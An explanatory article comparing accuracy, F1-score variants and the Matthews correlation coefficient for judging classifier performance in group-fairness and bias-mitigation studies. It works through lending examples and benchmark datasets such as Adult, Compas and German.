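# Accuracy, F1-score and the Matthews correlation coefficient in fairness evaluation

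## Group fairness, bias mitigation and the counts behind every metric

Group fairness means that a classifier treats groups of people, such as men and women, alike. Researchers who alter a classifier to make it fairer report both a fairness metric, which measures how far apart the groups still are, and a performance metric, which measures how well the classifier still predicts. The performance metric has usually been accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports that one method for improving fairness reduced accuracy by 1.6% and, on the same predictions, reduced the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), another performance metric, by 18.5%. Both metrics are calculated from the same four counts of correct and incorrect predictions, so the gap must come from how each metric combines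 them.

### Favourable labels, groups and rates

The binary classifiers discussed here take a record about a person and output one of two classes, one of which is favourable. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, defines a favourable label as one that gives its recipient an advantage, such as a loan or a job. A protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, splits the population into groups. The group that has historically had the advantage is called the privileged group, and the other is the unprivileged group.

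The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, is the field's standard example. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which is the favourable label. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data have that label. These percentages are the base rates of the two groups. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its members that the classifier puts in the favourable class. A classifier trained on Adult tends to select men at a higher rate because more of the men in the training data have the favourable label. Deleting the sex column helps little, since other columns correlate with sex.

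### The confusion matrix

Every metric below is calculated from the confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates predicted and true labels. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) give a loan example in *Fairness Metrics*. A hundred people apply, 60 from an orange group and 40 from a blue group, and a model predicts who would repay. Repayment is the favourable class and counts as positive.

| | Orange | Blue | Both |
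|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): would repay, predicted to repay | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| False negatives (FN): would repay, predicted to default | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| False positives (FP): would default, predicted to repay | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| True negatives (TN): would default, predicted to default | 12 | 16 | 28 |

Four performance measures follow directly, here for both groups together:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 64/100 = 0.64
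- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 36/48 = 0.75
- Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN) = 36/60 = 0.60
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = 12/40 = 0.30

Three quarters of the people the model approves would repay, so its precision is 75%. The model approves 60% of the people who would repay, so its recall is 60%. Neither formula includes TN, the number of defaulters the model correctly refuses.

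In "true positive" and "true negative", "true" means only that the prediction agrees with the recorded label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau whose past records favour Caucasian men for senior posts. A model that reproduces those records has high accuracy, and a capable woman turned down by both the bureau and the model counts as a true negative.

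### Three measures of the gap between groups

The fairness metrics in most of these studies compare the rates of the two groups:

- Statistical parity difference (SPD) = selection rate of the unprivileged group − selection rate of the privileged group
- Equal opportunity difference (EOD) = TPR of the unprivileged group − TPR of the privileged group
- Average odds difference (AOD) = ½ × [(difference in FPR) + (difference in TPR)], with both differences taken in the same order

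In the loan example, blue is the unprivileged group. The model selects 12 of 40 blue applicants and 36 of 60 orange ones, so SPD is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The true positive rates are 8/20 = 0.40 for blue and 28/40 = 0.70 for orange, so EOD is also −0.30. The false positive rates are 4/20 = 0.20 for blue and 8/20 = 0.40 for orange (the running text of Garg and colleagues' paper has these two swapped). AOD is the average of the differences in false and true positive rates, −0.20 and −0.30, which is −0.25. Studies usually report absolute values, here 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, where 0 is fairest.

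SPD ignores the true labels, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats as a serious flaw. A lender could satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. Where base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity. On Adult, it would select 31% of men and 11% of women, for an SPD of −0.20. The paper proposes two other criteria. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups. Equal opportunity requires only the same TPR, so that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. AOD and EOD measure departures from these two criteria, and a perfect predictor scores 0 on both. The case for keeping SPD is strongest where the labels are suspect, as at the employment bureau,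 because EOD and AOD are calculated as if those labels were correct.

AOD values from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers average the signed differences in FPR and TPR between groups and others average the absolute differences. If the FPR is 0.10 higher in the unprivileged group and the TPR is 0.10 lower, the classifier makes more errors of both kinds in that group, but the signed differences cancel and AOD is 0. Averaging the absolute differences gives 0.10. Chen and colleagues (2022) use absolute differences. Chen and colleagues (2023) use signed differences, as does *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021).

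Two protected attributes give four subgroups, such as white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women. The 2023 study defines SPD as the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup selection rates. If the four rates are 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, SPD is 30 percentage points. EOD is the same difference calculated from true positive rates, and AOD is calculated from the average of each subgroup's true positive and false positive rates.

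The choice between SPD and AOD, or between AOD and EOD, matters less than their definitions might suggest. Across 938 combinations of method, task and model in the 2022 study, mitigation's changes to AOD and EOD had a rank correlation of 0.91, and its changes to SPD and AOD had one of 0.87. The correlation was lower for SPD and EOD, at 0.69.

SPD, EOD and AOD are not useful on their own. A lender who refuses everybody has a selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of zero in every group, and so gets a perfect score on all three. A fairness evaluation therefore also needs a performance metric.

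### Where mitigation acts

A bias mitigation method can change the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the finished predictions (post-processing). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 123 use pre-processing, 212 use in-processing and 56 use post-processing. Some use more than one type.

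Reweighing (also written "reweighting") is a pre-processing method that leaves every training record, including its label, unchanged but gives some records more weight than others. Kamiran and Calders give an example of ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women got the job. If sex and success were independent, successful women would make up 30% of the ten (half of the 60% who succeeded). They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The same rule gives 0.75 to each successful man, 2 to the unsuccessful man and about 0.67 to each unsuccessful woman. With those weights, both sexes have a success rate of 60%.

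Fair-SMOTE, from Chakraborty and colleagues, also works on the data. It divides the training records into four subgroups by label and protected attribute, then generates synthetic records close to real ones until every subgroup is as large as the largest. It then deletes records for which a model's prediction changes when the protected attribute is flipped. Its predecessor, SMOTE, balances only the two labels, which on Adult widened the SPD between the sexes from 0.21 to 0.33 for a logistic regression. High-income women are about 3% of the Adult records and low-income men about 46%, so Fair-SMOTE has to enlarge the smallest subgroup more than thirteenfold. After balancing, half of the training records have the favourable label, while the unaltered test data keep a base rate of about 24%.

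Prejudice remover, the method with the 18.5% loss of MCC, acts during training. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues add a penalty for discrimination to the training objective.

Reject option classification is a post-processing method that applies to predictions close to the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. In that region, it assigns the favourable class to members of the unprivileged group and the unfavourable class to members of the privileged group. It needs only the model's outputs, so it suits an organisation that cannot retrain the model.

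All four methods leave the true labels of the test data unchanged, so TP + FN, the number of people who truly belong to the favourable class, is fixed. FP + TN is fixed for the same reason. A changed decision can only move a person between TP and FN, or between FP and TN. Any change in a performance metric after mitigation comes from these two kinds of move.

### The benchmark datasets, and which class is positive

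Most evidence on mitigation comes from a few public datasets. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 90% of fairness papers use at most three. The first five rows below follow their 2022 study, and the last row follows the 2023 one.

| Dataset | Prediction | Favourable label | Base rate | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Annual income | Above $50,000 | 24.8% | Sex, race |
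| Compas | Reoffending within two years | No recidivism | 54.5% | Sex, race |
| German | Credit risk | Good credit | 70.0% | Sex, age |
| Bank | Subscription to a term deposit | Subscriber | 12.7% | Age |
| Mep | Use of health care | Utilizer | 17.2% | Race |
| Default | Default on a payment | Default | 22.1% | Sex, age |

The base rates vary slightly with the version of the data. The 2023 study uses 48,843 Adult records instead of 45,222 and reports base rates of 23.9% for Adult and 54.9% for Compas. It also uses a second edition of the medical survey behind Mep, with a base rate of 16.8%. More importantly, the favourable class is the majority in German and Compas but a minority in the other four datasets in the table, and it is especially small in Bank.

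Some of the favourable labels are odd. One is subscribing to a term deposit, which is at least as good for the bank as for the customer. In the Default dataset, the favourable label is defaulting, which is bad for the borrower. The study most likely kept the dataset's own coding, in which 1 stands for default.

The Compas dataset shows most plainly that someone has to choose which class counts as positive. It contains criminal histories of defendants from Broward County, used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The favourable label for the defendant is "no recidivism", so in the 2022 study a true positive is a correct prediction that a person will not reoffend. A risk assessor would more naturally call the reoffender the positive case, as a doctor calls a test positive when it finds the disease. Garg and colleagues allow for this, giving a parolee's new crime as an example of a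 "positive" outcome that nobody desires. The favourable class is also not always the one a user cares about. For example, an advertiser with a fixed budget who wants to reach people on low incomes needs high precision on the unfavourable class in the Adult dataset.

In the loan example, counting defaulters as the positive class turns the 28 true negatives into true positives and the 24 false negatives into false positives, although the predictions themselves stay the same. Accuracy remains 0.64, but precision falls from 0.75 to 28/52, or 0.54, and recall rises from 0.60 to 28/40, or 0.70. The F1-score also changes because it combines precision and recall. SPD and AOD change only their sign, while EOD shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 because it now compares the share of defaulters correctly identified in each group.

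## How the F1-score is computed and what it leaves out

The F1-score combines precision and recall in one number, and researchers often report it when one class is much rarer than the other. It came to machine learning from information retrieval, the study of search systems. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to a 1979 textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen, who wanted a single number for how well a system finds relevant documents. The letter F reportedly comes from a 1992 mix-up with a different function in the same book.

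### From precision and recall to one number

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Writing both in terms of the confusion matrix gives the usual formula:

- 1/precision = (TP + FP) / TP
- 1/recall = (TP + FN) / TP
- F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The lender's model in the loan example has an F1-score of 72 / (72 + 12 + 24) = 0.667, which is between its recall of 0.60 and its precision of 0.75.

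A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two values than an ordinary average does. Suppose the lender approves six of the 60 applicants who would repay, and nobody else. Precision is then 1 and recall is 0.10. Their average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18, so a lender cannot get a high F1 by approving only a few very safe applicants. Van Rijsbergen justified the harmonic mean by assuming that the more precision users have already given up for recall, the less willing they are to give up more. Christen and colleagues reply that a geometric mean would also fit that assumption, which makes the choice of the harmonic mean look arbitrary.

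The general version, F-beta, lets the user decide how much more recall matters than precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

Setting β to 1 gives F1. With β = 2, a false negative counts four times as much in the denominator as a false positive. The lender's model scores 0.625 with β = 2, close to its recall, and 0.714 with β = 0.5, closer to its precision. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would want β below 1. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined the metrics in 3,867 machine learning papers for *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* and found a β other than 1 only once.

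### No true negatives in the formula

If 1,000 more defaulters applied for loans and the model refused them all, its accuracy would rise from 0.64 to 0.97, but its F1 would stay at 0.667. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, give a similar example about finding defective software components. A classifier with five cases in each cell of the confusion matrix flags half of the defective components and half of the sound ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. Another classifier has the same three other counts but 85 true negatives, so it flags only 5 of 90 sound components. Both have an F1 of 0.5. With 10 defective and 10 sound components, a classifier that flags 60% of the defective ones and 70% of the sound ones does worse than tossing a coin but has a higher F1, 0.52.

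F1 falls when a true negative (TN) becomes a false positive (FP) on the same test data, as when the lender newly approves a defaulter. But the size of the fall does not depend on the total number of defaulters. Twelve wrongly approved defaulters lower F1 by the same amount whether there were 40 defaulters or 4,000.

F1 usually changes when the two classes swap roles, because its formula includes true positives but not true negatives. With defaulters as the positive class, the lender's model has F1 = 56 / (56 + 24 + 12) = 0.609 instead of 0.667.

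The gap can be much larger. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes language software that had to decide whether "water" was a noun or a verb in a sentence. The word is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems always answered "noun". This strategy has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 for nouns, so its F1 is 0.95. For verbs, its F1 is 0. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state the positive class with every F1 value.

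### Base rates and the missing chance level

F1 also depends on how common the positive class is. Let p be the base rate, and express each count as a share of the whole population. Then TP = p·TPR, FN = p·(1 − TPR) and FP = (1 − p)·FPR, which gives

F1 = 2p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR + p)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) derives an equivalent formula. The first two terms of its denominator add up to the selection rate, so the denominator is the selection rate plus the base rate.

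A classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.842 when half the population is positive. When one person in a thousand is positive, its F1 is 0.016, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* calculates. This dependence on the base rate makes F1 hard to compare between groups with different base rates, such as the men and women in the Adult dataset.

For a classifier that says yes to everyone, TPR and FPR are both 1, and the formula reduces to

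F1 = 2p / (p + (1 − p) + p) = 2p / (1 + p)

The table applies both calculations to the base rates of the benchmark datasets.

| Dataset | Base rate | F1 with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1 | F1 if everyone gets the favourable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 12.7% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Mep | 17.2% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Default | 22.1% | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Adult | 24.8% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Compas | 54.5% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
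| German | 70.0% | 0.87 | 0.82 |

An F1 of 0.80 would be an excellent result on Bank. On German it would be worse than approving every applicant.

No single value of F1 means "no better than chance", because a random classifier's F1 depends on the base rate p and on how often it says yes. A classifier that selects a share q of people at random has TPR = FPR = q, so its expected F1 is about 2pq / (p + q). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this rises with q, so a classifier that has no information about individuals does best by saying yes to everyone. On Adult, tossing a coin for each person gives an F1 of 0.33. Guessing "yes" as often as the base rate gives 0.25, since F1 then equals p, as *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, calculates for its own baseline.

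*CHD-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on scans for congenital heart disease, includes baselines that do not use the scan. One of them reaches an average F1 of 0.20 across the defects, and three of the AI models scored between 0.18 and 0.23. Without that baseline, a reader might have credited those models with some diagnostic skill.

One remedy is to replace p in the formula with an agreed reference value. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls the result a calibrated F1. This score no longer varies with the base rate of the test data, but someone has to choose the reference value, and a lender may want a score that reflects the actual mix of applicants.

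Lipton and colleagues also show that, if a model's predicted probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the model can reach. A lender whose model can reach an F1 of at most 0.70 would maximise it by approving everyone with at least a 35% chance of repaying, whereas the cut-off for maximum accuracy is 50%. A mitigation method that approves more people with chances between 35% and 50% can raise F1 while lowering accuracy.

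### Several scores with the same name

Researchers use "F1" for at least four different quantities in binary classification:

- F1 for the favourable class = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for the unfavourable class = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the plain average of those two scores
- Weighted F1 = the average of those two scores, weighted by the size of each class

Here is how the lender's model compares with approving all 100 applicants:

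| | Model | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| F1, unfavourable class | 0.609 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.638 | 0.375 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.643 | 0.450 |

F1 for the favourable class is higher if the lender approves everyone than if it uses the model. Macro-F1 ranks the model well above approving everyone, because half of it comes from the F1-score for defaulters. It also stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. But it still depends on the base rate because both class F1-scores do, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI judges, points out. Weighted F1 is harder to justify than macro-F1. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that an additional error can raise it, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy.

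Even "macro-F1" is ambiguous. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) identifies two formulas for it in the literature. "Averaged F1", the version above, calculates F1 for each class and then takes the average. "F1 of averages" averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro-F1 as F1 of averages.

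For the lender's model, averaged F1 is 0.638 and F1 of averages is 0.647, which is a small difference. But Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1 and that the gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 100 cases of each class right and makes 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. One class has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and the other has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so averaged F1 is also 0.02. Average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, so F1 of averages is about 0.5 too, even though the classifier is wrong 98% of the time. If the errors are split evenly between the two directions, both formulas give 0.02.

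The formulas can also rank two classifiers differently. This matters particularly in fairness research, because the gap between the formulas depends on the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, which mitigation often changes. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1.

Many papers don't say which version of F1 they report. Blagec and colleagues counted 63 names for F1 and its variants. Opitz checked 42 papers describing competitions in language processing and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One competing team had developed its system with averaged F1, unaware that the organisers were using F1 of averages. These counts come from machine learning in general, but a fairness paper that reports "F1" with no class or formula is ambiguous in the same way. On German, approving everyone scores 0.82, 0, 0.41 or 0.58, depending on which of the four quantities the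 paper means. Christen and colleagues report an F of 0.462 for putting everyone in the positive class on German, because their positive class is the 30% of applicants with bad credit.

### Weights that depend on the classifier

A different criticism concerns how F1 balances precision against recall. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, show that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average:

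F1 = w · recall + (1 − w) · precision, where w = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

The ratio of recall's weight to precision's, w / (1 − w), is (TP + FN) / (TP + FP), or the base rate divided by the selection rate. In the loan example, 60 people would repay and the model approves 48, so recall has a weight of 0.56. If a mitigation method raised approvals to 72, that weight would drop to 0.45. Hand and Christen object that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and what the user wants, not on the classifier being evaluated. They consider F1 a fair comparison only between methods that predict the same number of positives. Bias mitigation often breaks that condition, since changing who is approved tends to change how many are approved.

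This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because it applies only if F1 is read as a weighted average of precision and recall. Christen and colleagues describe a variant called F-star, TP / (TP + FP + FN). In lending, it is the share of correct approvals among all applicants who either would repay or were approved. The lender's model scores 36/72, or 0.5. F-star has no shifting weights and always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, so anyone who finds it sensible has little reason to reject F1's rankings because of the weights.

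The more practical difficulty is that very different classifiers can have the same F1. Christen and colleagues give an example with 300 positive and 700 negative cases, which might be 300 applicants who would repay and 700 who would default:

| | Cautious model | Generous model |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved (of 300) | 195 | 280 |
| Defaulters approved (of 700) | 12 | 148 |
| Precision | 0.942 | 0.654 |
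| Recall | 0.650 | 0.933 |
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

They advise researchers never to report F1 without precision and recall.

### Do correct refusals matter in lending and hiring?

The usual defence of F1 is that some tasks have only one class of interest. For example, people don't judge a search engine by how many irrelevant pages it left out, a number that is enormous and usually unknown. Powers thinks a better measure always exists, but even he accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone who cares about only one class. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, likewise say that leaving out true negatives suits some aims and not others. Christen and colleagues propose asking whether there is clear evidence that mistakes about one of the classes are irrelevant.

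Lending fails that test. Suppose a good loan earns the lender one unit and a default costs it five. The cautious model in the table earns 195 units and loses 60, for a profit of 135. The generous model earns 280 and loses 740, for a loss of 460. Yet their F1-scores are identical. Their F-beta scores with β = 0.5 are 0.86 and 0.70, so a lender who knows its costs can partly correct for this. Few fairness studies have such cost data, because the benchmark datasets mostly record outcomes rather than money.

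In hiring, it is less clear whether a metric can leave out correct rejections. An employer with ten posts and a thousand applicants looks mainly at the shortlist, much as a person searching the web looks at the first page of results. But employers screen applications largely to avoid interviewing unsuitable people, and every correct rejection saves an interview. Yao and Shepperd, who want MCC to replace F1, argue similarly that software engineers value a correct "no defect" prediction because they can spend less time testing that component.

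F1 can penalize a fairer model when the labels are biased, as at the employment bureau. If the model selects a capable woman whom the bureau rejected, she counts as a false positive and F1 goes down, just as accuracy does. The possible appeal of F1 here is that it leaves out true negatives, so a model gets no credit for rejecting her.

Fairness metrics are another reason to count correct refusals. AOD includes the false positive rate, so it depends on the true negatives in each group. Researchers who report AOD alongside F1 for the favourable class therefore count correct refusals when they measure fairness but not when they measure performance.

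## How the Matthews correlation coefficient is computed and how balanced it is

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) includes the correct refusals that F1 for the favourable class leaves out. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, trace it to a 1975 paper in which B. W. Matthews compared predicted and observed protein structures. Statisticians call the same quantity the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

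### A correlation between decisions and outcomes

The usual formula multiplies the correct counts together, subtracts the product of the incorrect counts, and scales the result:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the loan example, the four bracketed sums in the denominator are the 48 people approved, the 60 who would repay, the 40 who would default and the 52 refused. The numerator is 36·28 − 12·24 = 720 and the denominator is about 2,447, so MCC is 0.294.

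An ordinary correlation gives the same answer. Let Y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default, and let D be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The correlation of Y and D is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

- The mean of Y is the base rate, p = 0.60, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) = 0.490.
- The mean of D is the selection rate, q = 0.48, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)) = 0.500.
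- Y·D is 1 only for true positives, so its mean is 0.36. The covariance is 0.36 − pq = 0.36 − 0.288 = 0.072.
- MCC = 0.072 / (0.490 · 0.500) = 0.294.

The 0.288 is the expected share of true positives if the lender approved 48 people at random. The model finds 36 good applicants, while approving at random would yield about 29. MCC is therefore 0 on average for random decisions, whatever the base rate. It is 1 if every decision is correct and −1 if every decision is wrong.

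Making defaulters the positive class swaps TP with TN and FP with FN, which changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so MCC stays at 0.294, whereas F1 falls. MCC also stays the same if only FP and FN are swapped. The lender's model has 12 wrongful approvals and 24 wrongful refusals. A model with 24 wrongful approvals and 12 wrongful refusals would have the same MCC, although a lender with costly defaults would much prefer the first. The MCC formula has no parameter like the β in F-beta to express that preference.

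### How MCC depends on precision and the selection rate

Two simpler measures help explain what a given MCC means. Informedness is TPR − FPR, the approval rate of people who would repay minus that of people who would default. For the lender's model it is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Markedness is precision plus negative predictive value, minus 1, where negative predictive value is the share of refused applicants who would default. For the same model it is 0.75 + 0.538 − 1 = 0.288, which is the difference between the share of approved applicants who would repay (75%) and the share of refused applicants who would repay (46%).

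Both measures are the covariance from above, divided by a different variance. The selection rate is q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, so

covariance = p·TPR − pq = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

MCC = (TPR − FPR) · √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

The same steps, starting from the decisions instead of the outcomes, give MCC = markedness · √[q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))]. Multiplying the two equations cancels the square roots and gives MCC² = informedness · markedness. A positive MCC is thus the geometric mean of informedness and markedness, here √(0.300 · 0.288) = 0.294. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) derive these identities slightly differently in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*.

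Bias mitigation can change MCC through the square root in its formula, which contains the selection rate q. On the Adult dataset, where p is 0.248, a classifier with a TPR of 0.576 and an FPR of 0.076 selects 20% of people and has an MCC of 0.54. If mitigation raises both TPR and FPR by 0.15, informedness stays at 0.50, but the selection rate rises to 35% and MCC falls to 0.45. The fall reflects lower precision, since most of the newly selected people do not have the favourable label.

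### When all predictions are alike

If the lender approves everyone, TN and FN are both 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. D no longer varies, so its correlation with any other variable is undefined. Chicco and Jurman replace the two zeros with a tiny number ε and show that the result shrinks towards 0 in proportion to √ε. They therefore set MCC to 0, and do the same when all the test cases belong to one class but the predictions vary. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020) instead leave uniform predictions out of the plots in *The MCC-F1 curve*.

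Setting MCC to 0 is convenient for fairness research because a lender that approves everyone has perfect fairness scores. With this convention, the lender's MCC is 0 on every dataset that contains both classes, however high its F1.

Chicco and Jurman make an exception if only one cell of the matrix is nonzero. MCC is then 1 if all the predictions are correct and −1 if all are wrong. This produces odd jumps in small groups. If the model approves all ten members of a group, MCC is 1 when all ten would repay but 0 when one of them would default.

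### The case for MCC over accuracy and F1

Chicco and Jurman want MCC to replace accuracy and F1 in binary classification generally, mainly because MCC is high only if a classifier does well on both classes. The 2021 paper specifies that a high MCC requires a high TPR, a high true negative rate (1 − FPR), high precision and a high negative predictive value, while a high F1 guarantees only high precision and recall.

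The paper's clearest scenario has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people, with sickness as the positive class. The classifier identifies 90 of the sick patients but labels all 9 healthy people as sick. (According to the text, it recognises one healthy person, but the confusion matrix shows none.) Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, while MCC is −0.03. The classifier does worse than labelling everyone sick, which would give an accuracy of 0.91 and a marginally higher F1.

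This is the only one of their six scenarios in which MCC alone exposes the problem. They judge accuracy or F1 to be suitably low in the other five as well. Macro-F1 would also have helped in the first scenario, because the F1-score for healthy people is 0, which lowers the average to 0.47. The argument is strong against reporting accuracy or a single-class F1 alone, but weaker against macro-F1.

MCC also separates the three classifiers from Yao and Shepperd that have nearly the same F1:

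| TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | MCC | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 | The same |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Much better |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.52 | about −0.1 | Worse |

Yao and Shepperd collected eight studies of software defect prediction that reported both F1 and MCC. The two metrics disagreed about which of two classifiers was better in 23% of 4,017 comparisons. Defective components are usually rare, so the rate could be different on data such as German, where the positive class is the majority.

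F1 and MCC differ most when true negatives are few, and they can be close when there are many. As the number of true negatives grows, with the other counts fixed, MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 remains their harmonic mean. If 1,000 more defaulters apply to the lender and the model correctly refuses them all, MCC rises from 0.294 to 0.654, close to the unchanged F1 of 0.667.

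### Balanced between classes, but not across base rates

Writers often call MCC a "balanced" measure that works even when the classes have very different sizes. In *Never Mind the Metrics*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) traced this claim to a Wikipedia edit from July 2007. Later editors cited papers that did not make the claim. Cao and colleagues repeat the claim almost word for word.

Zhu (2020), in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset*, disputes this, concluding from experiments that MCC deteriorates seriously on imbalanced data and is unsuitable for it. The disagreement is partly about what "balanced" means. MCC treats the two classes symmetrically, but it still changes with the base rate when TPR and FPR stay fixed. The table applies the formula to the classifier used earlier for F1, which has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1.

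| Dataset | Base rate | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 12.7% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mep | 17.2% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Default | 22.1% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Adult | 24.8% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Compas | 54.5% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| German | 70.0% | 0.87 | 0.65 |

MCC varies less than F1 over this range. At a base rate of one in a thousand, though, it would be only 0.07.

Chicco and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. A test detects 99% of sick people and clears 95% of healthy ones, and one person in a thousand is sick. Informedness is 0.94, but MCC is 0.136 because, unlike informedness, it includes precision. Whether that low value is a fault depends on what the user wants to evaluate. The test itself is good, since a positive result raises the probability of disease nineteenfold. But that probability is still only about 2%, so a doctor who treated everyone with a positive result would be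 wrong 98% of the time.

Informedness can mislead in the other direction. In another of their examples, a classifier correctly labels 90,000 of 100,000 positive cases and 9 of 10 negative cases. Informedness is 0.80, but MCC is 0.03 because only 9 of the 10,009 negative predictions are correct. If the negative predictions were refusals of credit, nearly everyone refused would have been a good customer.

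A lender assessing decisions about its own applicants therefore has good reason to want a metric that responds to the base rate, but a researcher comparing results from different datasets does not. Chicco and colleagues advise against comparing MCC across datasets and recommend informedness instead. They compare a classifier that gets 70% of each class right on balanced data with one that gets 80% of each class right where only 5% of cases are positive. The first has an MCC of 0.40 and the second 0.30, but the second would score 0.60 on the balanced data. The same problem arises within one dataset when groups have different base rates. Comparing results before and after mitigation on the same test data avoids it, because the base rate is fixed.

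They also recommend informedness for judging how close a classifier is to guessing. If a student copies the correct answers to half the questions on a yes-or-no exam and tosses a coin for the rest, informedness is 0.50 on average, the fraction copied. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, MCC is only 0.33. So although an MCC of 0 means performance is no better than chance, an MCC of 0.33 doesn't mean it is one third of the way from chance to perfection.

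Lovell and colleagues show the influence of the base rate by plotting FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis and drawing contours through the points where a metric has the same value. These contours are straight for accuracy and F1, but for MCC they are parts of ellipses whose shape depends on the base rate. The slope of a contour shows how much TPR must rise to offset a given rise in FPR. At a base rate of 50%, a classifier whose FPR rises from 2% to 10% keeps an MCC of 0.5 if its TPR rises by 13 percentage points, from 44% to 57%. At a base rate of 10%, its TPR has to rise by 30 points, from 41% to 71%. A mitigation method that approves more people from both classes will therefore tend to lose more MCC where the favourable class is rare.

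### Is AUROC a better alternative?

Li compared 18 metrics across 156 simulated data scenarios and five types of model to find the one that changes least with the base rate. That metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The result is not very surprising, because this definition compares one case from each class. Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue for the MCC over AUROC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*.

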